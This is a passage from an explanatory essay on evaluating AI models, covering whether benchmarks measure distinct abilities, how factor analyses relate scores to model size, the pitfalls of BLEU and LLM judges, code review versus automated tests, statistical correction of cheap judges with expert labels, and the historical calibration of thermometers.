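Desai and colleagues also checked whether a shared format could explain agreement among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that a language model grades (an *LLM judge*). They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a concept 0.138. When they combined the two formats that don't use an LLM judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

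In this comparison, LLM judges graded only refusal benchmarks, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge. Separating judged benchmarks from the rest is therefore almost the same as separating refusal from reasoning and comprehension. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks rank models alike anyway, so the split fits the data well whether or not judges impose their own ranking on what they grade. Regrading four of the benchmarks with a different judge left the result unchanged, which makes the quirks of one judge an unlikely cause but doesn't separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal.

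The only refusal benchmark scored without a judge, a multiple-choice test from SG-Bench, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. The format could explain this, but it could also be that picking a safe option from a list and declining a real request are different abilities.

The bias benchmarks provide better evidence because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. If these are two stable traits, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree, and so should race scores. But the average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. In these benchmarks, the design of the test affects scores more than the kind of bias being measured.

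### A bias test that ranks models like a reasoning test

BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reads carelessly.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). An improvement in BBQ accuracy could therefore mean less bias or just better reading. BBQ accuracy was nevertheless the only bias benchmark in the release reports for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

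The comparison is weak evidence, since the other bias benchmarks hardly agree with one another and even a sound bias test could fail to correlate with them. But Burnell and Hao's data had already linked BBQ to their reasoning factor, and BBQ's items suggest why. The same procedure also did not reclassify every benchmark. OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, stayed much closer to its own label than to any capability.

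DecodingTrust-Fair has the opposite problem, because knowing more may lower a model's score. Models use a person's age, education, race and other attributes to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000, and they lose points if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may produce larger differences. The benchmark's scores were closer to those of knowledge benchmarks by 0.14, and the correlation was negative.

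A score can also mix two causes in a way that no table of correlations will reveal. WMDP tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, but Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, so its low accuracy is a poor measure of how much it knows.

### Separating ability from model size

Kearns suspected that the general dimension in language models' scores largely reflects their size. Similarly, if researchers gave children aged 4 to 16 tests of reading, arithmetic and long jump, one factor would account for most of the differences in their scores, and that factor would largely be age.

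The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects as they change places. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. In a standard factor model, the leading factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. A language model's parameter count explained 47% of the variance in this factor (R² = 0.474), although the factor analysis used no information about size. Larger models do better on nearly every task, so a procedure that extracts whatever makes scores rise together will tend to pick up size.

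Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, gives size a place of its own:

capability k = wₖ × log(size) + remainder

transformed score on task i = Σ λᵢₖ × capability k + error

The weight wₖ describes how strongly capability k grows with size, and the remainder allows two equally large models to differ. The loading λᵢₖ links the capability to the task, and the error absorbs peculiarities such as confusing wording. The transformation accounts for guessing and for the fact that accuracy levels off near 100%:

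transformed score = log[(accuracy − c) / (1 − accuracy)]

Here c is the accuracy of pure guessing, and each task also has its own constants for difficulty and steepness. With five options, c is 0.2, so an accuracy of 60% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.39.

In this model the dominant factor disappears, and Kearns concludes that it was really a proxy for size. The intermediate results point to a different cause:

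| Analysis | Share of common variance, largest factors | R² with model size, same factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Transformed accuracy | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
| Transformed accuracy, with size in the model | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

The transformation alone splits the dominant factor, and adding size changes almost nothing. The new factors track size about as closely as the old one did. Adding size does improve the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh fit against complexity, but slightly worsens the measures of absolute fit.

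An ability can be real even if it tracks model size, just as reading ability is real even though it improves with age in children. If larger models are generally more capable, a true measure of general capability should correlate with size. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the agreement between tasks has some other source.

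Kearns also tested how well the estimated capabilities predict a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relation to the held-out task on the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use. Model size alone was a much worse predictor than scores on other tasks, with an error of 3.561.

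The advantage over principal components is less certain. The structured model was more accurate on 12 of 19 tasks, but about 70% of its total advantage comes from one of them, a puzzle about when someone could have visited a place. Kearns reports p = 0.637 for the difference, using a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Both methods predicted the same tasks, so a paired test is more suitable. A paired test on the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence.

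### No economic factor, but better predictions

In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that general tests miss. Zhu used release dates instead of parameter counts, which are mostly secret for leading commercial models. The data came from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Four benchmarks were economic: GDPval for professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 for command-line work, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking for tasks such as serving a bank's customers. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

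Zhu first tested whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor. Principal component analysis converts twelve standardised scores into twelve uncorrelated components. The *eigenvalue* of a component is the amount of variance it captures, and the twelve eigenvalues add up to 12. The largest was 9.53, or 79% of the total, and the next was 0.91. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of those from random data of the same size. The threshold for the second component was 1.57, so only the first was kept, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. The result was the same after Zhu removed the linear effect of release date from every score.

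In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark and predicted its standardised scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small, the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 compared with the average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) and raised the share of variance predicted from 77% to 81%.

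These results are compatible because the tests set very different bars. The first component accounts for 9.53, which leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven. To pass, the second would have needed 1.57, or 64% of the remainder. It had 37%, about four times the average for the eleven, so there was structure that could hardly have passed the test. Much less structure is needed to improve predictions. Suppose two models have the same average, but one is better at using tools and the other at recalling facts. Predictions based on the average give both the same GDPval score. Predictions based on three factors can differ, and if this helps a little for most models, the error falls reliably.

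Better prediction still isn't evidence of a distinct economic ability. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. And when Zhu extracted three factors anyway, a test of broad knowledge loaded on the factor with the economic benchmarks at 0.69, more strongly than τ³-Banking (0.54) or τ²-Bench (0.50).

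The advantage also depends on the prediction method. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. This is probably because a linear method can add the factors together and recover something close to the average, whereas a tree has to approximate the sum by splitting on one factor at a time, with only 96 cases to learn from. Both tree methods predicted worse than ridge regression even from the average alone, which favours the linear result. However, Zhu's plan, fixed before the data were collected, did not name a method, so the test should be repeated on new models with the method chosen in advance.

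### What the five views make of these results

If a construct gets its meaning from how it relates to other constructs and measures, the overlap between reasoning and knowledge is a serious problem. A general factor would produce a high correlation between them, but tests of the same ability should still correlate more strongly than tests of different abilities, and these benchmarks don't show that pattern. Until they do, "reasoning benchmark" describes what the questions look like rather than an established difference between models.

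Borsboom would be less troubled, because more training may improve reasoning and knowledge together without making them the same thing. He would want to change one without changing the other. Researchers could, for example, give a model a reference library and check whether its knowledge scores rise while its scores on self-contained puzzles stay the same.

Those who think validity is a property of conclusions would look at each claim separately. BBQ accuracy supports the claim that a model answers BBQ-style questions well. A company that says its new model is less biased than the old one also has to rule out that the new model scores higher just because it understands text better.

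Someone who only wants to rank models or make predictions doesn't need to know what the general dimension is. One index is enough for many choices, but Zhu's predictive result is a reason to keep publishing the separate scores too. Buyers should compare models of about the same age, because release date accounts for about half the variance in the leading factor (R² = 0.505).

The demand for exact definitions applies most directly to the safety results. Some bias benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' collection penalise any difference in how a model treats groups, while others reward different treatment when the context calls for it. The same behaviour could therefore raise a model's score on one kind and lower it on the other, even if both tests work as intended.

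Desai and colleagues accept that weak correlations may mean that a concept has several parts, as with the Apgar score. This is a fair defence of the individual tests, but if the parts of bias are unrelated, a good score on one is no evidence of a good score on the others, and a release report that includes only BBQ leaves most of the concept unmeasured. The defence is also too easy to make after the fact, since any two tests that disagree could be measuring different parts of a concept.

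### Tests that could settle the matter

The reply that bias has many sides can be tested if its defenders name the sides in advance. If they divide bias into stereotyped answers, unequal decisions and offensive language, different methods of measuring the same part should give similar results, even if results differ between parts. If two careful tests of unequal decisions still rank models differently, the reply fails, at least for that part.

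To separate the effect of a test's format from the effect of the concept it tests, researchers could test reasoning, knowledge and refusal each as multiple choice, as free answers scored against a key, and as free answers scored by an LLM judge. They could then compare scores when the format changes but the concept stays the same, and vice versa. Human graders should also score a sample of the judged answers. If the humans rank the models as the judge does but multiple choice ranks them differently, the difference is more likely to come from how models respond to the format than from the judge.

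Even a perfect pattern of correlations among benchmarks would not show whether any of them matters outside the collection. Testing that requires an outside criterion. For economic benchmarks, clients could assess finished work without knowing which model did it, and researchers could check whether the four economic scores improve predictions of those assessments beyond what the other eight scores provide. For bias, researchers could submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name to hiring systems built on different models. If BBQ accuracy predicts how differently the systems treat the paired applications, among models of equal general capability, then BBQ deserves to be called a bias benchmark.

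## Whether automatic scoring can stand in for expert judgement

Professionals can usually tell good work from bad in their own field, but their judgements take a long time to collect. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare AI models' work with that of human professionals on 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Such evaluations are also hard to extend to new models. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts graded models on executive decisions. The paper notes that a different group of experts would give different scores, and that the original group may not be available when the next model comes out.

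Evaluators look for an automatic score that tracks careful expert judgement. Researchers in machine translation have tested such scores against human ratings for more than twenty years, and many of the mistakes they found are easy to repeat when language models are the judges.

### Counting shared word sequences

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced the translation score BLEU in 2002. It compares a machine translation with a human one, the reference:

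BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the reference, and c and r are the lengths of the machine translation and the reference. As *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) explains, the shares don't penalise a translation for leaving words out, and the brevity penalty BP partly makes up for this.

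Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning". Translation A is "the committee will meet on Monday", and translation B is "the committee will not meet again on Monday morning".

| | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Two-word sequences | 4 of 5 | 6 of 8 |
| Three-word sequences | 2 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| Four-word sequences | 1 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
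| Brevity penalty | 0.72 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Translation B has the opposite meaning and gets the higher score. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, so accidents like this partly average out when they compare systems.

Papineni and colleagues checked BLEU against human ratings of five Chinese-to-English translators, three programs and two people. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for raters who spoke only English and 0.96 for bilingual raters. But five data points are very few, and the two people translated much better than the programs of the time, so almost any score that separated the people from the programs would have correlated highly with the ratings.

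### How a few bad systems inflate a correlation

If four translation systems have human ratings and metric scores of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the correlation between ratings and scores is zero. Adding one terrible system at (−10, −10) raises it to 0.95, although the scores are still uncorrelated with the ratings among the original four.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this effect in data from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs annual competitions for translation systems and the metrics that score them. They removed systems whose human ratings were unusually far from the median and recalculated the correlations. They ignored the metric scores when choosing which systems to remove, because using them could have hidden the metrics' mistakes.

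| Languages | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | ESIM, a trained neural network | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English to German | YiSi-2, which uses no reference | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2 looks nearly as good as BLEU when all 22 English-to-German systems are included, but its scores are uncorrelated with the human ratings once the two outliers are removed. The last row shows the opposite effect, where misjudging one bad system makes a metric look worse than it is on the others.

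Researchers mostly use BLEU to decide whether a new system beats an old one, so Mathur and colleagues also compared 1,362 pairs of systems. Published papers typically report gains of 1 or 2 points on BLEU's 100-point scale, but a difference of that size matched a real difference in human ratings only about half the time. At gaps of 3 to 5 points, people still considered about a quarter of the pairs similar in quality. Agreement among automatic metrics is weak evidence that they are right. The five metrics tested work in different ways, but more than half of each metric's errors were errors that all five made.

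### What WMT found in 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic raters across 16 language pairs. Raters based on large language models were best at telling which of two translation systems was better overall, but three older metrics that use a reference translation did best on single passages. One of them, chrF, is similar to BLEU but counts sequences of characters instead of words.

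Part of this pattern is unsurprising, because a rater that makes large random errors on single passages can still rank systems well when the errors average out over hundreds of passages. Averaging doesn't explain why the older metrics beat newer ones on single passages, which they had not done in recent years. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs further analysis. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), the 2026 competition measures performance on single passages by correlating the differences between translations' scores, whereas the 2025 measure counted how often a rater put translations of the same passage in the right order.

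WMT still relies on people for its official ranking of translation systems. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used automatic metrics and warned that it might favour systems that use similar metrics to choose among their own candidate translations.

### Language models as judges

A language model can give a high score to a good translation that shares few words with the reference, and it can grade a report that has no reference at all. Such an LLM judge can either choose the better of two answers or score a single answer. Comparing every pair takes many judgements, since 50 models form 1,225 pairs. Scoring each answer on its own takes fewer, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

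Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench conversations with those of human experts. With ties excluded, GPT-4's verdict matched an expert's 85% of the time, and two experts' verdicts matched each other 81% of the time. Many later evaluations have cited this result to justify using a language model as a judge.

GDPval's tasks are harder to grade, because they involve documents, spreadsheets and slides that take a professional about seven hours to produce. Its automatic grader, based on GPT-5, chooses between a model's work and a person's. Patwardhan and colleagues code each verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the person's is, and 0.5 for a tie. With H for the expert's verdict and A for the grader's,

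agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another (70.8%). But the experts usually preferred the person's work to the model's. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied only 47.6% of its comparisons. So a grader that always chose the person's work, without opening any files, would have agreed with the experts more than half the time for every model, and much more often for the weak ones. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider their grader a full substitute for experts.

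Agreement "within one point" can be even less demanding. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash rate the novelty of 600 research papers from 1 to 5 and compared its ratings with scores derived from reviewers' comments. For the novelty of a paper's problem and method, the two were within one point for 94–97% of papers but matched exactly for only 43–58%. The reference scores averaged about 3, and a judge that gave every paper a 3 would be within one point of all of them except the 1s and 5s.

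The same model turned the reviewers' comments into the reference scores, so the judge and the reference could share its biases. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, because on the papers from one conference, NeurIPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no part in producing the reference scores and still came within one point of them slightly more often than Gemini did. The problem may be worse in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which reports a judge's agreement on 54 code samples. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those experts scored the other 39.

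### Why high agreement is not enough

A judge that is right most of the time can still rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the ranking can reverse completely. Suppose the judge supplies the answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. Their true scores are 85 and 95. On those 20 questions, the judge marks correct answers wrong and gives credit for wrong answers, because they match its own. Model A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95, and model B scores 80 + 5 = 85.

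Real models' errors don't overlap so neatly. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU's questions correctly, judge the ten best models on that benchmark. Its ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. They also calculated that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of each model's outputs, its ranking is certain to be correct only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, the gap must exceed 30 percentage points, but leading models often differ by two or three.

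### Position, length and a judge's own outputs

Some of the judges' errors follow known patterns. Zheng and colleagues tested for *position bias* by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24% and usually picked the first answer. An evaluator can ask for both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, but this doubles the number of comparisons.

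"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for *length bias* by taking 23 answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These models are old, and the experiment suggests that stronger judges resist simple padding. It is weaker evidence on whether they resist added text that looks useful.

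It is harder to show that judges favour their own outputs, because a model's answers may really be better. Zheng and colleagues therefore used human verdicts as the baseline. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25 points higher, but the data were too limited to establish that the models favoured themselves. In GDPval, which is newer, the GPT-5-based grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement when it graded models from other companies, and it agreed with experts less on the work of capable OpenAI models. The general difficulty of grading good work doesn't easily explain the wider gap on its own, because it should also lower the experts' agreement with one another.

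### Breaking the verdict into a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad verdict with several narrower ones:

score = sum of (weight × points for each criterion) / sum of weights

Narrow questions are easier to answer consistently. *Hy-MT3* reports that its rubric-based translation grader was far more consistent than human annotators. This is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that the grader's scores match expert judgement, because a grader that gave every translation the same score would be even more consistent.

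A fine scale can also suggest more precision than a judge has. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a study by Thonet and colleagues in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its grades separated only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, so an answer graded 9 was not reliably better than one graded 7.

The larger problem is deciding what belongs in the rubric. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that one set of rubrics for research reports took experts over 2,800 hours to write. A language model can write them faster, but if it can't look anything up, it may not know what a good report should now contain. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested this with 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. For each question, they generated one report with current information and others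 using only what was known by an earlier date. An existing grader with model-written rubrics scored the current reports 50.02 for comprehensiveness and those almost a year out of date 50.04.

Their own system uses an agent that searches the web, then turns each essential fact into a yes-or-no question. Human annotators gave these questions an average of 0.92 out of 1 for relevance, clarity and verifiability, compared with 0.79 for questions from a model without tools. This is good evidence that the questions are sensible, but they can still leave out something an expert would notice.

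### Software tests and the people who maintain the software

Programmers can score code automatically, without a language model, by running it against a set of tests. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified give an agent a real problem from a public software project and score its solution with tests based on the original human fix. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) calls passing such tests a necessary first step but not a complete evaluation. Passing shows that the code does what the tests check, but the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, documented and easy to change later.

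METR, which evaluates AI models, compared automatic scoring with expert judgement in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed all the tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work.

| Problem | Among 11 solutions that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
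|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests caught failures of core function but revealed little about anything else. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task. That estimate rests on only four solutions, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

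METR (2026) fixed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all of them years before.

METR used that figure, which measures how much expert verdicts vary, to adjust the models' scores. It divided each model's acceptance rate by the figure, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted by maintainers would score 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were for failing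 to solve the problem or breaking other code.

The adjustment corrects for good solutions that maintainers reject, but not for bad ones that they accept, so it may make the models' scores too high. But maintainers may have recognised some of the human solutions, which would make the 68% too high and the models' adjusted scores too low. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be different now.

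Tests can also be too strict. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives the example of a test that requires the exact wording of an error message, so an equally good fix with different wording fails. Overly strict tests seem rare in SWE-bench Verified, whose developers had people screen the tests. METR's maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

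A maintainer's approval is an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed programs before and after 30 accepted changes that coding agents claimed would improve performance. Nine of the changes brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Here the automatic measurement was closer to the ideal than the maintainers' decisions, because timing a program is a better way to measure its speed than reading its code.

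### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert labels

An evaluator who can afford a few hundred expert verdicts doesn't have to choose between them and the judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for combining the two in 2023, called *prediction-powered inference*:

estimate = judge's mean on the unlabelled outputs + (experts' mean − judge's mean on the labelled outputs)

Suppose an automatic judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. Experts label another 200, of which the judge passes 78% and the experts pass 70%. The judge's pass rate on the labelled outputs is 8 points higher than the experts', so the estimated expert pass rate on the 10,000 is 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.78) = 0.72.

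Without the correction, the evaluator would report 0.80 with a standard error of only 0.004. Grading a million more outputs would make that wrong answer look even more certain. The corrected estimate has two sources of random error:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − expert) / n

N is the number of unlabelled outputs and n the number of labelled ones. The second term depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. Suppose the 200 labelled outputs divide like this:

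| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 136 | 20 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 40 |

The variance is then 0.16/10,000 + 0.1136/200, which gives a standard error of 0.024. The 200 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.032. Reaching a standard error of 0.024 with expert labels alone would take about 360 of them, so using the judge saves about 160.

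If the judge disagreed with the experts on 60 of the 200 outputs instead of 24, but was still 8 points too generous on average, the standard error would be 0.039, and the experts' labels alone would give a more precise estimate. A refined version of the method therefore takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the experts' mean, and gives the judge less weight when it correlates less with the experts. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the experts' labels alone.

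The correction assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same population as the others. If experts label only short outputs because those are quicker to read, the 8 points may not apply to long ones. The judge must use the same model and instructions throughout. The expert labels must also be correct on average, because the method moves the estimate towards them whether or not they are right.

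Each evaluated model also needs its own correction because, as with the regulator's cheap safety test, the error can differ between models. If a judge scores one model 8 points too high, an evaluator can't assume it will do the same for the next.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's two error rates instead. The judge passes 136 of 140 good outputs (97%) and 20 of 60 bad ones (33%). The simplest version of this approach solves for b, the share of the 10,000 outputs that is good. The judge should pass a share of 0.97b + 0.33(1 − b), and setting this equal to 0.80 gives b = 0.73. This version can still work if the labelled sample contains too many bad outputs, as long as the two error rates stay the same.

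### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. For pass-or-fail verdicts, let ρ be the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts. However many outputs the judge grades, a corrected estimate that uses n expert labels can be at most as precise as an estimate from n / (1 − ρ²) expert labels alone. In the example above, the judge and the experts agree on 88% of the outputs, but ρ² is about 0.50, so the 200 labels can give at most the precision of about 400.

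The main result is that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. This holds when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, because ρ² then cannot exceed 0.5.

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 outputs and the judge is wrong about 100 of them. If the judge misses 50 failures and wrongly fails 50 good outputs, only half of the 100 outputs it fails are real failures. ρ² is then about 0.2, and 200 expert labels combined with the judge's scores give only about as much precision as 250 expert labels alone.

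Experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench fit the theory. With pass-or-fail verdicts, judges could reduce the labelling by less than a factor of two, and often much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could reduce the labelling by up to a factor of four. Such a judge may be realistic for checking whether a report cites the sources it claims to cite, but is less likely for deciding whether a difficult argument is correct.

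*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proposes ranking translation metrics by how much human annotation they save. An evaluator with a labelling budget can interpret this saving more easily than a correlation. The saving also has to come from the outputs the evaluator cares about, so it can't be achieved just by detecting one terrible system.

### When to trust a judge

How accurate the judge must be depends on the decision. Dorner and colleagues show that if the true scores of any two models differ by at least ε, a large enough sample will rank them correctly as long as the judge's bias is below ε/2 for every model. For models 4 points apart, that means a bias below 2 points for each. If the judge disagrees with experts as often as in the example above, measuring its bias to within 2 points takes about 1,100 expert labels per model. Separating models 20 points apart takes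 far fewer labels.

An evaluator could test whether to trust a judge by having several experts independently grade random outputs from many models, including some stronger than the judge. The evaluator would report the judge's bias for each model and compare the judge's agreement with the experts to two baselines: the experts' agreement with one another, and the agreement between the experts and a trivial judge, which always gives the most common verdict. If the bias were about the same for every model, the judge could be trusted to rank them even if its scores were too high. The evaluator would have to repeat the check with new models, since the judge's bias may be different for them.

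When the experts are unreliable, a judge that often disagrees with them might be bad, or it might be better than they are. A larger panel can help to tell these cases apart. If ten experts grade each output, the evaluator can compare each expert with the average of the other nine, and compare the judge with the same averages. A judge that comes closer to those averages than most experts do is probably more accurate than a single expert, unless the experts share a mistake.

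Where experts share mistakes, the evaluator needs outputs whose quality can be established some other way. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of judges focus on human preferences, and their benchmark, *JudgeBench*, uses pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. Evaluators can also plant errors in good work and count how many the judge and the experts find, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. For natural errors, evaluators could require the judge to support each objection with something people can check, such as an input that makes a program fail or a calculation that contradicts a report. Experts may be able to confirm an error this way even if they could not have found it themselves. These checks show whether the judge's objections are right, but not how many errors it has missed.

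## Checking a score when the ideal answer is unavailable

Expert labels can correct a cheap judge only if the labels are right on average, and for some ideals nobody can supply such labels. The evaluator's problem is then circular, because testing a measure requires true values, which can't be found without a measure that already works. Physicists had the same problem with temperature, and they made progress without an independent list of true temperatures.

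### How physicists came to trust the air thermometer

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The circle has four steps in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
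3. The inference needs a law that gives X for every Y.
4. To test that law, we would have to know X as well as Y.

The choice of law makes a large difference. Suppose we mark several thermometers 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between the marks evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right thermometer fluid by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50. Mercury came closest to the calculated temperatures. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 and the alcohol thermometer read 33.7. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton objected that nobody had established this, and establishing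 it would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When the air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault used only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

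Regnault's test assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true temperature. The test needed very little theory of heat, but Regnault did use mercury thermometers to correct for the small amount of air in his instrument's connecting tubes. This was acceptable because the correction was small and the final readings agreed.

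Regnault did not prove that air expands evenly with temperature. At about 320°C, a thermometer filled with a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer. If thermometers of the same type agreed but the two types differed, his test would not show which type to keep. A thermometer stuck at 20 would pass a test of agreement alone, and only the fixed points at 0 and 100 rule it out. Those points also took work to establish. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

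Chang calls the longer process *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. This is how they came to trust thermometers over the sensations that had first justified using them. Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers, none of which was beyond doubt, and found that they all put the freezing point of mercury near −40°C. Lord Kelvin then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, revised the definition, and worked with James Joule to connect it to the behaviour of real gases.

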